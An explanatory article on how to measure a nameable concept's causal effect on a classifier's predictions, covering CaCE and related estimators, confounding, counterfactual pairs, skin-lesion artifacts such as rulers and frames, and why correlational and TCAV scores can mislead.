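# Interventional estimates of a concept's causal effect on model predictions

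## What does it mean to intervene on a concept?

An interventional estimate of a concept's effect measures how much a trained classifier's output changes when someone changes one nameable property of the input and leaves everything else as it was. The property might be a ruler in a photograph of a skin lesion, or praise for the food in a restaurant review. Researchers in explainable machine learning, the study of why models make their predictions, use these estimates to distinguish properties that affect a prediction from those that are only correlated with it. The definitions come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions.

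Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, begin with a hypothetical photograph classifier. The presence of cars and the presence of bicycles have a correlation of 0.8 in its training images, but the images are varied enough, and the classifier powerful enough, that it does not rely on cars to recognise bicycles. Editing the cars out of photographs of bicycles leaves the score for "bicycle" virtually unchanged. Many explanation methods would still wrongly identify "car" as a reason for the prediction "bicycle", because cars are common in the images where the classifier finds a bicycle.

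In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) write a classifier as a function *f* that turns an input into K scores, one for each class it can assign. A skin-lesion classifier may return 0.1 for "malignant", and its user then applies a threshold, often 0.5, to get a yes or a no. The score carries more information than the answer, since it can rise from 0.1 to 0.4 without changing the answer.

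A concept is a property of the input that a person can name, such as "car" or "bicycle". Goyal and colleagues also count "night time" and "brightness above some threshold". Individual pixels are not concepts. An explanation can give every pixel an importance weight, but Yeh and colleagues point out that these weights only show which parts of a single image matter to the model, and that people may prefer an explanation in terms of concepts.

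### How an artifact becomes a shortcut

Some concepts, called artifacts, have no bearing on the correct label. In photographs of skin lesions, examples include the ruler that doctors lay beside a lesion to show its size and the black frame that some dermatoscopes (the magnifying instruments that take these photographs) leave around the picture. Yet in the image collections, black frames often accompany malignant lesions and ruler marks tend to accompany benign ones, according to *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023).

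Training adjusts a classifier until its outputs match the labels, and a frame that predicts the label can help with this as much as a feature of the lesion can. A classifier that relies on such a cue has learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. One of its examples is a pneumonia classifier that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could then make a reasonable guess from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

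*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes two ways that cues come to correlate with labels. The correlation may exist in the world, as with waterbirds, which appear in front of water more often than landbirds do. It may also come from how the data were collected, as when a photographer's signature appears on the waterbird pictures and on none of the landbird pictures. In both cases, the images and labels do not specify which feature defines the class. If the background is easier to learn than the bird, or less noisy, the trained model tends to rely on the background.

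A classifier can be trained on data that contains a correlation without using it as a shortcut, like the hypothetical bicycle classifier, so nobody can find a shortcut by studying a dataset alone. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch, 2020) describes an experiment in which Bissoto and colleagues covered every lesion in a skin-image dataset with a black mask and trained a classifier on what remained. It still ranked malignant cases above benign ones more than 73% of the time, about ten points below the result on the original images. So the rest of the picture, or the outline of the mask, contains information about the diagnosis (black boxes in place of the masks gave almost the same result). The experiment doesn't establish whether a classifier trained on ordinary images uses that information. Some classifiers do respond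 to things that are not part of the lesion. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a certified network whose melanoma scores rose when surgical skin markings were present. Its specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly clears, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%.

### From concepts to input to prediction

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first can change the second. For a classifier, arrows run from the concepts to the input and from the input to the prediction. To explain how concepts can cause an image, Goyal and colleagues generalise an earlier argument about handwriting, in which someone intends to write a 7, the intention produces a movement of the hand, and the movement produces the image. The causes of a street photograph are the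 objects in the street, the light, the angle and the camera, and those of a restaurant review include what the writer thought of the food.

A structural causal model, a tool that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, puts the graph into equations. Each equation computes something from its direct causes and from a random input that stands for everything left out. Two are enough here:

$$(C_0, C_1, \ldots, C_k) = h(\varepsilon_C)$$

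$$X = g(C_0, C_1, \ldots, C_k, \varepsilon_X)$$

Each *C* is a concept, with the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, and *X* is the image or text. The function *h* determines which concepts occur and which occur together, so the correlation of 0.8 between cars and bicycles comes from *h*. The function *g*, the generating process, turns the concepts into pixels or words. The random inputs ε<sub>C</sub> and ε<sub>X</sub> are independent of each other, and ε<sub>X</sub> covers whatever the concepts leave open, such as the exact shade of the car. The explained model, the trained classifier under study, turns *X* into the prediction *f*(*X*). The concepts affect the prediction only through *X*.

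Confounding enters through *h*. Busy streets have both cars and bicycles, so a busy street is a common cause that makes the two vary together, although neither causes the other. Because bicycles raise the bicycle score, photographs with cars will tend to have higher bicycle scores than photographs without cars, even if the classifier's output does not depend on cars. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends keeping the word "confounder" for common causes like this one, because some machine-learning papers use it for the shortcut feature itself.

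Text has the same problem. *CausaLM* (2020) gives an example in which texts about one politician contain more positive adjectives than texts about another. Comparing texts with and without those adjectives then mismeasures their effect on a classifier's output, because the politician's name changes too.

### Setting a concept and observing it

Pearl's do-operator distinguishes setting a concept to a value from observing it at that value. Conditioning on *C* = 1 selects the inputs that happen to have the concept, while intervening, written do(*C* = 1), gives an input the concept whether or not it would otherwise have had it. In the equations, *h* draws all the concepts as before, the intervention overwrites one of them with the chosen value, and *g* runs on the result. *Causality, mediation and time* explains that, on the graph, the intervention removes the arrow that points into the variable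 and changes nothing else, which is why Pearl calls it surgery.

Suppose we have 1,000 photographs, half of them with a bicycle. Cars appear in 450 of the 500 photographs with a bicycle and in 50 of the 500 without, so the correlation between bicycles and cars is 0.8. One classifier gives a bicycle score of 0.9 when there is a bicycle and 0.1 when there is none, whether or not there is a car. A second, faulty classifier gives a bicycle score of 0.82 when there is a car and 0.18 when there is none, whether or not there is a bicycle.

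| Average bicycle score | Photographs that have a car | Photographs that lack one | All photographs, do(car = 1) | All photographs, do(car = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that responds only to bicycles | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Classifier that responds only to cars | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

Conditioning gives a difference of 0.64 for both classifiers. Intervening gives 0 for the good one and 0.64 for the broken one. Goyal and colleagues call this average difference under intervention the causal concept effect. More generally, *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) states that two different causal models can generate the same observed distribution. The effect of an intervention depends on the causal model, so the observed distribution alone does not determine it.

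The comparison in the first two columns is crude because it doesn't hold bicycles constant. Among photographs that contain a bicycle, the good classifier's apparent response to cars vanishes. Adjusting this way works here because bicycles are the only thing that needs to be held constant, and the photographs containing them have been counted. According to *Reconciling Causality and Statistics*, observation can replace intervention when we can measure the direct causes of the variable in question. Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone can make this adjustment with confidence for natural images, because nobody has the complete causal graph behind them or can hope to account for every confounder.

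So it would be better to intervene, and this is easy for half of the graph. The last arrow, from input to prediction, is the classifier itself, and the investigator can run it on any input, including the same photograph before and after an edit, with no confounding at that step. A doctor testing a drug can't make the same comparison, because no patient can both take the drug and not take it.

The arrows from the concepts to the input make intervention hard, because nobody can retake the same street photograph at the same instant without the car. Goyal and colleagues give a harder case, the effect of the concept "male" on a classifier for "doctor". The ideal intervention would replace each male doctor in an image with a female doctor in the same clothes and the same position. Changing a pixel is much easier, but the question is how the concept affects the prediction.

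Investigators can instead replace the natural generating process with a simpler one that they control. For example, they can paste a fixed picture of a car onto an existing photograph. This is also a process that leads from a concept to an image, and Goyal and colleagues allow it as a choice of *g*. However, it measures the effect of a pasted car, which may differ from the effect of a car that was in the original scene.

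### Inserting and removing an artifact

Artifacts are often easy to intervene on, because a ruler or a frame is already an addition to the picture. A photograph without a ruler has *C* = 0, and pasting one in produces a copy that represents the same photograph under do(*C* = 1). A photograph with a ruler has *C* = 1, and painting the ruler out produces its counterpart under do(*C* = 0). Each original and its copy form a counterfactual pair, two inputs meant to differ in only one concept. The score with the ruler minus the score without it estimates the ruler's effect on that photograph. This assumes that the edit changes little besides the intended concept, as Rahman and colleagues stipulate for skin images. Insertion and removal start from different photographs, so their average effects need not agree.

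The black frame helps distinguish the kinds of estimate that researchers use. A correlational estimate measures how scores differ between photographs that came with a frame and those that came without one. An attribution-based estimate measures how much of a prediction is due to the frame and how much to other parts of the image. An interventional estimate measures how much the score changes when someone adds or removes the frame.

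Mikołajczyk and colleagues used attribution to identify possible influences on a classifier's predictions, then intervened to test them. They computed maps of the pixels that contributed to each prediction and grouped the images and their maps together into four clusters. One cluster held mostly pictures with black frames, and another held mostly light-coloured lesions, very often with a ruler in view. To test whether frames and rulers affected the predictions, they inserted each artifact into 884 photographs and compared each photograph's scores with and without it. They chose insertion because removing a real artifact is, in their words, "a very complicated task".

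Adding a frame changed the malignancy score by an average of about 31 percentage points for malignant lesions and 32 for benign ones, and 197 of the 884 photographs switched to a malignant prediction, although a frame usually covers no part of the lesion. Adding a ruler changed the score by an average of only 2.2 points for malignant lesions and 1.2 for benign ones. Adding a red circle, which does not occur naturally in the datasets, changed it by 2.3 and 1.5 points, so on average the ruler had no more effect than an arbitrary mark. In individual photographs, however, a ruler could change the score by as much as 22 points.

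Later experiments tried to make their edits more realistic. *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022) copied real rulers and hairs from some photographs into others. Adding rulers usually shifted predictions from malignant towards benign, as expected if the classifier had learned the association in the data. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* inserted frames into every test image and tested three classifier architectures. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms, fell by between 12.7% (EfficientNet) and 56.62% (ViT).

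## How is a concept's causal effect defined and calculated?

For a concept *C* that is either present or absent, Goyal and colleagues write the causal concept effect (CaCE), their name for the average difference under intervention, as

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}_g[f(X) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f(X) \mid do(C=0)]$$

𝔼 denotes an average over the inputs that the generating process *g* can produce. If *f*(*X*) is a malignancy score and *C* is the presence of a ruler, a CaCE of 0.1 means that the average score would be ten percentage points higher with a ruler in every photograph than with a ruler in none. Statisticians call this difference the average treatment effect, with the ruler as the treatment and the score as the outcome.

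This average doesn't tell us what a ruler did to one particular photograph. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, a benchmark of restaurant reviews that people rewrote, argue that the most practical question is why a model gave its output for an actual input. They therefore define an individual causal concept effect (ICaCE). For a review *x* that someone wrote in circumstances *u*, it is the effect of changing the concept to the value *c*′:

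$$\mathrm{ICaCE}_f(x, c') = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=c', U=u)] - f(x)$$

The circumstances might be one particular dinner. The first term is an average because the same dinner with worse food could have led to many differently worded reviews. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built *LIBERTy*, a set of benchmarks based on causal models that they specified themselves. They compare the ICaCE to an individual treatment effect, which is the effect of a treatment on one patient.

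Both quantities are theoretical, and researchers estimate them from counterfactual pairs. The estimated ICaCE is the output on one member of the pair minus the output on the other, and the estimated CaCE is the average of these differences over *n* pairs:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CaCE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_i^{C=1}) - f(x_i^{C=0})\right]$$

A human rewrite is only one of the texts that the altered dinner might have produced, so another writer's version would give a somewhat different estimate. Toker and colleagues avoid this by fixing every random input, including the word choices of the language model that writes the text. Only one counterfactual text is then possible, so the ICaCE estimate is exact for their generating process.

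Goyal and colleagues estimated the individual effect of glasses for a classifier that labels faces as women or men. They trained it on images in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. The classifier gave one photograph of a person in glasses a score of 0.88 for "woman". After a generative model redrew the face without glasses, the score was 0.40, so the estimated effect of the glasses was 0.48. For another photograph and a classifier trained on a 60/40 split, the scores were 0.94 and 0.92, an effect of 0.02.

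### Clean and contaminated photographs

This invented example uses four photographs of skin lesions. Two are clean, and we paste a ruler into each. The other two are contaminated, meaning they came with a ruler, and we paint it out.

| Photograph | Edit | Score without ruler | Score with ruler | Effect of the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, A | Insertion | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Clean, B | Insertion | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
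| Contaminated, C | Removal | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Contaminated, D | Removal | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

In every row, the effect is the score with the ruler minus the score without it, whichever photograph is the original. The average effect is 0.35 for insertion and 0.20 for removal.

These numbers don't contradict each other, because the two edits estimate effects for different populations. Insertion estimates what a ruler does to photographs that lack one, which statisticians call the average effect on the untreated. Removal estimates what rulers do to the photographs that have them, the average effect on the treated. The CaCE covers everyone, so it weights the two by how common they are. If 10% of the images in a population have rulers, it is

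$$0.9 \times 0.35 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.335$$

Simply averaging the four rows gives 0.275, which is the answer for a population in which half of the images have rulers.

Contaminated photographs may respond less because their already high scores have little room to rise, or because lesions that doctors measure differ from other lesions. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured how much the scores of reward models, which rate a language model's answers, respond to attributes such as helpfulness. They found that the two averages can differ substantially. They see no general reason for the averages to agree and recommend choosing the one that fits the question. For example, a clinic needs the effect on photographs with rulers if it is considering banning them, and the effect on photographs without rulers if it is considering introducing them.

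A study's design can determine which inputs an effect is averaged over, even if no one discusses that choice. *OCCAM* (2026), a method for explaining image classifiers, removes concepts from images and records how the prediction changes. Because it can only remove a concept from images that contain it, its averages describe only those images.

### Concepts with more than two values

A digit may be any of several colours, and a review may praise the food, criticise it or not mention it. One solution is to define a separate effect for each change from a value *b* to a value *a*, by putting *a* and *b* in place of 1 and 0. Goyal and colleagues also want a single number for a concept with *N* values. They take *b* as the base value and average over all the others, but the formula they print is

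$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n \neq b}\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=n)] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=b)]$$

The sum leaves out *b*, so it has *N* − 1 terms, but the divisor is *N*. Suppose a classifier ignores colour and always gives a score of 0.65, and there are 13 colours, as in the experiment with coloured digits. The twelve terms add up to 7.8, and dividing by 13 gives 0.60. Subtracting 0.65 gives an effect of −0.05, although the true effect is zero.

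Perhaps the sum should cover the subtraction too. The classifier that ignores colour then gets its zero, but every other effect shrinks to 12/13 of its proper size, and a concept with two values gets half the effect that the original definition gives it. A plain average over the other values divides by *N* − 1:

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq b}\left(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=n)] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=b)]\right)$$

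Dividing by *N* would make sense only if the average included the base value, which contributes zero. This error matters most in comparisons between concepts with different numbers of values.

Abraham and colleagues report the effect of each change separately. They trained BERT, a language model, to predict a review's rating from one to five stars. Replacing negative comments about the food with positive ones raised the predicted rating by an average of 1.90 stars, removing negative comments raised it by 1.00, and adding positive comments to reviews that didn't mention the food raised it by 0.82. By definition the two smaller effects should add up to the large one, but their sum is 1.82 because each figure averages over a different set of reviews, those with a suitable pair for that change. The estimator in Toker and colleagues avoids this problem by setting both values in turn on every text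 in the dataset, whatever the text's original value.

### When individual effects cancel

If a ruler raises the scores of half the photographs by 0.30 and lowers those of the other half by 0.30, the CaCE is zero, even though the ruler changes every score.

Abraham and colleagues define an absolute causal concept effect, but it doesn't help here. It takes the absolute value of the CaCE for each pair of values and averages over the pairs:

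$$\mathrm{ACaCE}(C) = \frac{1}{\text{number of pairs}}\sum_{\{c, c'\}}\left|\mathrm{CaCE}(c \to c')\right|$$

Taking the absolute value measures how much a concept matters regardless of the direction in which it changes. Changing a concept from negative to positive has the opposite effect of changing it from positive to negative, so the two would cancel in an ordinary sum. But the absolute value is taken after averaging over inputs, so it doesn't recover effects that cancelled between photographs, and the ruler's measured effect is still zero.

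Taking the absolute value of each input's effect before averaging keeps opposite effects from cancelling out, and gives 0.30 in this example. Toker and colleagues do this when they measure how sensitive a model is to a concept, but for each text they also add up the absolute changes over all output classes. With two classes, the ruler would get 0.60, because the benign score falls by as much as the malignant score rises.

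However, small accidental disturbances from the editing don't cancel out in an average of absolute values, so a concept with no effect will still get a positive number. One remedy is to make a meaningless edit of similar size, like the red circle that Mikołajczyk and colleagues drew on skin photographs, and see how large a number it produces. Plotting the individual effects also helps, because it shows whether a small signed average comes from many small effects or from large opposite ones.

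### A confidence interval for paired differences

An investigator who edits a sample of photographs wants to know how far the sample average might be from the average for all photographs of that kind. Each pair gives one difference *d*<sub>i</sub>, and the calculation uses only these differences. With *n* pairs, an average difference *d̄* and a standard deviation *s*, the usual 95% interval is

$$\bar{d} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar{d})^2}$$

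The multiplier *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. It is about 2 for large samples and 12.7 for two pairs. The two clean photographs in the ruler example have differences of 0.40 and 0.30, so *s* is 0.071 and the interval runs from −0.29 to 0.99, which is too wide to show whether the effect is positive or negative. A hundred clean photographs with the same average and spread would give an interval from 0.336 to 0.364.

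Pairing makes this precision possible. Scores vary a lot from one lesion to the next, but subtracting two scores for the same lesion removes that variation. If the individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, comparing 100 photographs with rulers to 100 different photographs without rulers would give an interval about five times as wide.

For the whole population, the standard error *s*/√*n* of each group enters with the group's weight:

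$$SE = \sqrt{0.9^2\,SE_{\text{insertion}}^2 + 0.1^2\,SE_{\text{removal}}^2}$$

This treats the share of images with rulers as known. If someone estimated the share from a sample, that adds further uncertainty.

The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. In *CEBaB*, several pairs can come from the same original review, and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. It is better to average within each original first, or to resample whole groups of related reviews. The interval covers only the choice of inputs, not mistakes in the edits, which a larger sample would repeat, or the slight differences between classifiers when the same model is trained again. Abraham and colleagues measured the variation from retraining by training BERT five times. The 1.90-star estimate for food had a standard deviation of 0.03 across runs.

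### The generating process and the output scale

The effect depends on the generating process *g*, as with the pasted car, so Goyal and colleagues attach *g* to the average in their definition. "Contains a ruler" doesn't specify the ruler's length, its position or whether it covers part of the lesion, so *g* determines these. In text, the instruction to the writer determines such details. Reber and colleagues, who had a language model rewrite answers, point out that "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information or clarification" describe different changes, so they define different attributes.

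The definition also assumes that *g* can change one concept without changing the others. Goyal and colleagues note that this can fail when concepts are mutually exclusive. For example, changing a photograph from midday to night adds the concept "night" but also removes "midday".

Then there is the scale of the output. The ruler example used probabilities, but a classifier usually computes logits first. For two classes, the logit of a probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches differences near 0 and 1. A third option is to record only the predicted class. If a score of 0.5 or more counts as malignant, the same four photographs give these average effects:

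| Output scale | Insertion | Removal | Population with 10% rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.335 |
| Logit | 1.54 | 1.17 | 1.50 |
| Predicted class (malignant = 1) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

A ruler changes the predicted class of every clean photograph and of no contaminated one. The choice of scale can also change which photograph shows the largest effect. Photograph A shows the largest change in probability, from 0.30 to 0.70, but photograph C shows the largest change in logits, because going from 0.60 to 0.90 is an increase of 1.79, compared with 1.69 for A. No scale is the correct one, though predicted classes matter most to someone who acts on the diagnosis.

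*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) reports results on two of these scales for CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. Removing the ten most influential concepts changed the predicted class for 16.9% of 5,000 images, compared with 1.4% for ten random concepts, and lowered the logits much more than removing the random concepts did. A flip rate has no sign, so it doesn't show which class gained. When there are many classes, a fall in one logit may not change the probabilities, because they stay the same if all the logits fall equally.

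*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that adding a concept would produce a given prediction, among inputs that lack the concept and did not receive that prediction. In the example, the probability for the ruler and "malignant" is 1, because adding a ruler changes the prediction to "malignant" for both clean photographs. The calculation excludes contaminated photographs and any clean ones that the classifier already labels malignant.

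With many classes, the effect is a list of changes in probability, one for each class, which investigators have to condense into one number. For ten digits, Goyal and colleagues average the absolute changes over the classes. The total gain and total loss can each be at most 1, so this average can't exceed 0.2, and a value of 0.1 is half the maximum. Language models output scores for a whole vocabulary, so they need a different convention. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) computes a probability from only the logits for the words "positive" and "negative".

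That paper estimates its effects by comparing unpaired images with and without a feature in a balanced test set. The estimates are interventional only if the balancing has removed every other systematic difference between the two groups.

### Direct and total effects

Changing one concept may change others. If a job applicant had been a man rather than a woman, her education and work history might have been different too. The direct effect of a concept is its effect on the prediction when the other concepts are held fixed. The total effect also includes the indirect effect, which comes through changes in the other concepts.

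Toker and colleagues specify a causal model of violence against nurses that makes the difference easy to calculate. (They chose the numbers to test explanation methods and don't claim that they describe real nurses.) Leaving out the rounding, the model computes the severity of violence as

$$Y = 0.5\,(\text{gender} + \text{department}) - 0.2\,(\text{age} + \text{race} + \text{licence} + \text{tenure} + \text{seniority}) + \ldots$$

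Gender is 0 for women and 1 for men, so changing it from 0 to 1 has a direct effect of 0.5. But other equations make department, licence and seniority depend on gender. The department's value rises by 0.5, which raises *Y* by 0.25. The licence value rises by 0.3, which lowers *Y* by 0.06, and seniority rises by 0.19, which lowers it by about 0.04. The total effect is therefore about 0.65. Age doesn't depend on gender, so it stays the same in both calculations.

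A concept's causal effect is its effect on the outcome in the causal model. Suppose a classifier reads an interview with a nurse, and the concept is the nurse's gender. The total effect compares the classifier's output on the original interview with its output on one written after the nurse's gender has changed and the department, licence and seniority have changed with it. The direct effect uses an interview in which only the gender differs.

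Researchers use the name CaCE for both direct and total effects. Goyal and colleagues' equations overwrite one concept after all the concepts have received their values, so the others can't change in response and the effect is direct. Abraham and colleagues likewise asked writers to change one aspect of a review and keep the rest the same. Toker and colleagues let the change alter other concepts through the causal model before the text is written, which gives a total effect. The two effects are equal for a ruler pasted into a photograph because no other concept changes. They can differ greatly for gender in a job application, where a classifier that ignores every word about gender may still show a large total effect through work experience.

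### Interventions inside the model

All of these effects start with a change to the input. It is also possible to leave the input alone and change the numbers that the model computes from it, its internal representation. If *e* is the part of the model that turns an image into a representation and *r* is the part that turns the representation into a prediction, the two kinds of effect are

$$\text{input level: } r(e(x^{C=1})) - r(e(x^{C=0})) \qquad \text{representation level: } r(z^{C=1}) - r(z^{C=0})$$

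where *z* is the representation *e*(*x*) after someone has edited it. An input-level experiment only requires the ability to run the model and see its scores, which is all that *OCCAM* assumes. A representation-level experiment requires access to the model's interior and a way of finding the concept there.

Concepts are easy to find in a concept bottleneck model because it first predicts a set of named concepts, each with its own unit, and then computes the label from those units. The function *torch_concepts.nn.compute_cace* in the PyTorch Concepts library sets one unit to 1 for every input, then to 0, and returns the average difference in the target. For a concept with several values, the user supplies a list of probabilities such as (0, 0, 1).

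The estimate from setting a concept unit in a bottleneck model is called CaCE, but it skips the step from image to concept. If the model's "ruler" unit strongly affects the diagnosis but rarely switches on when the image contains a ruler, setting the unit will show a large effect, while pasting a ruler into the image will show almost none. Setting the unit can also understate the effect, because a pasted ruler may switch on the unit for "irregular border", and setting the ruler unit would miss that.

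In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) add a layer of concept representations to an existing model. They divide the total effect on the output into a direct effect, an indirect effect through each concept and a remainder for interactions. The direct effect is zero because the input can reach the output only through the concept representations. They explicitly limit their claims to effects that run from concept to output within this architecture, which excludes effects that start at the input.

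The units in an ordinary network aren't labeled with concepts, so researchers look for a direction in the representation that corresponds to the concept. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses two kinds of edit to study why a classifier prefers one class to another, such as beagle to English foxhound. It either breaks the representation into a weighted sum of concepts and changes the weights, or removes the part of the representation that lies along the concept's direction.

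Removing a concept this way can estimate only some of its effects. CausaLM and INLP, two methods that Abraham and colleagues tested, delete the information about a concept. They can therefore estimate what happens when a review no longer mentions the food, but not what happens when praise of the food turns into criticism. Toker and colleagues used a similar erasure method only on their medical dataset, where a symptom can be absent. Gender and occupation have no such empty value, so the effect of erasing them is not well defined. CausaLM also trains a new classifier on the altered representation, so its estimate compares two classifiers, and part of the difference may come from the retraining.

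## How do correlational and attribution-based estimates differ from interventional ones?

The simplest correlational estimate is the conditional expectation difference (ConExp), which Goyal and colleagues use as a baseline:

$$\mathrm{ConExp}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid C=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid C=0]$$

The correlational estimate uses the CaCE formula without the do-operators. It doesn't require editing the inputs, so anyone with a classifier and a set of inputs labelled for the concept can calculate it.

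### Why ConExp is biased

Suppose that a classifier's output is

$$f(X) = a + bL + cC$$

*L* is 1 if the input belongs to the class and 0 if it doesn't. The number *b* is the classifier's response to the features that define the class, and *c* is its response to the concept. Intervening on the concept changes *C* and leaves *L* alone, so the CaCE is *c*. Conditioning on the concept selects inputs that may also differ in *L*:

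$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid C=1] = a + b\,P(L=1 \mid C=1) + c$$

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid C=0] = a + b\,P(L=1 \mid C=0)$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$\mathrm{ConExp} = c + b\,[P(L=1 \mid C=1) - P(L=1 \mid C=0)]$$

Everything after *c* is bias. It is zero if the classifier doesn't respond to the class features, or if the class is equally common among inputs with and without the concept.

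Suppose two classes have 500 inputs each, and the concept is present in 450 inputs of class *L* = 1 and 50 of class *L* = 0. Then *P*(*L* = 1 | *C* = 1) is 0.9 and *P*(*L* = 1 | *C* = 0) is 0.1. If *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the ConExp is 0.8 and the CaCE is 0. The good bicycle classifier from the car example has *b* = 0.8, so conditioning gave a difference of 0.64 even though the classifier ignores the concept.

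Goyal and colleagues built a dataset of images that each showed a single bar, and trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour and made the same prediction whether a bar was red or green.

The bias can also hide an effect. If *b* = 0.5 and *c* = −0.4 with the same data, the concept lowers every score by 0.4, but the ConExp is −0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.

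### Adjusting for measured concepts

As with the cars and bicycles, comparing inputs within each class closes the gap if nothing else needs to be held constant:

$$\sum_{l} P(L=l)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid C=1, L=l] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid C=0, L=l]\big)$$

In the example, the difference within each class is exactly *c*. The formula still works when the concept has different effects in different classes, because it weights each difference by the size of the class. But it needs inputs with and without the concept in every class, and here only 50 inputs of each class have the rarer value. If every photograph of a bicycle also had a car in it, there would be no bicycle photographs without a car to compare them with.

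Adjustment fails when an unmeasured factor that affects the prediction also varies with the concept. Among malignant lesions, for example, doctors might place rulers beside the larger ones. If the classifier responds to size, comparing malignant lesions with and without rulers attributes part of the effect of size to the ruler. Holding every pixel constant doesn't solve this, because the pixels depend on the concepts, so the ruler can't vary either.

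Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE* (Missingness-aware Causal Concept Explainer), assume that the output is a linear function of several concepts and show that leaving some of them out can bias the estimated effects of the rest. Suppose that good food and good service each raise a predicted restaurant rating by one star, and that 80% of reviews with good food also report good service, compared with 30% of reviews with bad food. A regression with labels only for food will estimate its effect as 1 + (0.8 − 0.3) = 1.5 stars.

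One way to adjust for unobserved concepts is to add "pseudo-concepts" to the regression. These are what remains of a language model's numerical representation of each text after subtracting whatever the observed concepts can predict linearly. In a test that hid two of the four labelled concepts in *CEBaB*, the estimates for a BERT classifier had an average distance of 1.02 from the effects measured on human rewrites, compared with 1.29 for a simpler regression on the visible concepts.

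This improvement probably comes from how the method calculates an individual effect, rather than from removing the bias. The method predicts the output for the changed review and subtracts the model's actual output for the original one, so a closer fit to each review reduces the error even if the coefficient stays wrong. In a least-squares regression, adding predictors that are uncorrelated with the existing ones (strictly, orthogonal to them) leaves the existing coefficients unchanged, so the estimate for food would still be 1.5 stars.

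### How TCAV works

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a model's internal activations. As Yeh and colleagues describe the procedure, the investigator collects a set of images that show the concept and a set that don't, runs both through the network and records the activations at a chosen layer. The investigator then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector *v* is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the images with the concept.

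The next step uses images of the class under study, *k*. For each image, the investigator calculates the directional derivative, which is the rate at which the score for the class changes when the activations *z* move a tiny distance along *v*:

$$S_k(x) = \nabla_z f_k(x) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of images in the class for which this derivative is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of images in class } k \text{ with } S_k(x) > 0}{\text{number of images in class } k}$$

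To rule out chance, the investigator repeats the procedure with random images in place of the concept examples. The concept counts as related to the class only if its score differs significantly from the scores from random images.

TCAV can give a high score to a concept that has no effect if the example images also differ in a correlated concept. For example, a layer could represent the coloured bars with two units. The first is 1 for a vertical bar and 0 for a horizontal one, the second is 1 for green and 0 for red, and the model's score for "vertical" is the value of the first unit. If the examples come from the biased dataset, 90% of the green bars and 10% of the red ones are vertical, so the average activations are (0.9, 1) for green and (0.1, 0) for red. A simple separator uses the difference between these averages, (0.8, 1), as the "green" direction. A step in this direction also increases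 the first unit, which raises the "vertical" score for every image, so the TCAV score is 1.0 even though colour has no effect.

Goyal and colleagues measured a TCAV score of exactly 1.0 on their network that ignored colour, and they suspect that the correlation caused it. A trained separator might give orientation less weight than in this example, but TCAV counts only the sign of the derivative, so a small positive weight can produce the same score as a large one. Choosing green and red examples with the same mix of orientations would solve the problem here. But this is another way of adjusting for a confounder, and it works only for confounders the investigator knows about.

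Even with a pure direction, a derivative can differ from the effect of a whole change. Suppose that a unit *r* is 1 when an image contains a ruler and 0 otherwise, and the network adds max(0, *r* − 0.5) to the malignancy score. For a photograph without a ruler, the derivative is zero because raising *r* slightly doesn't change the score, but pasting in a ruler raises the score by 0.5. The TCAV score also discards the size of the derivatives, so it can't distinguish a concept that slightly raises every score from one that greatly raises every score.

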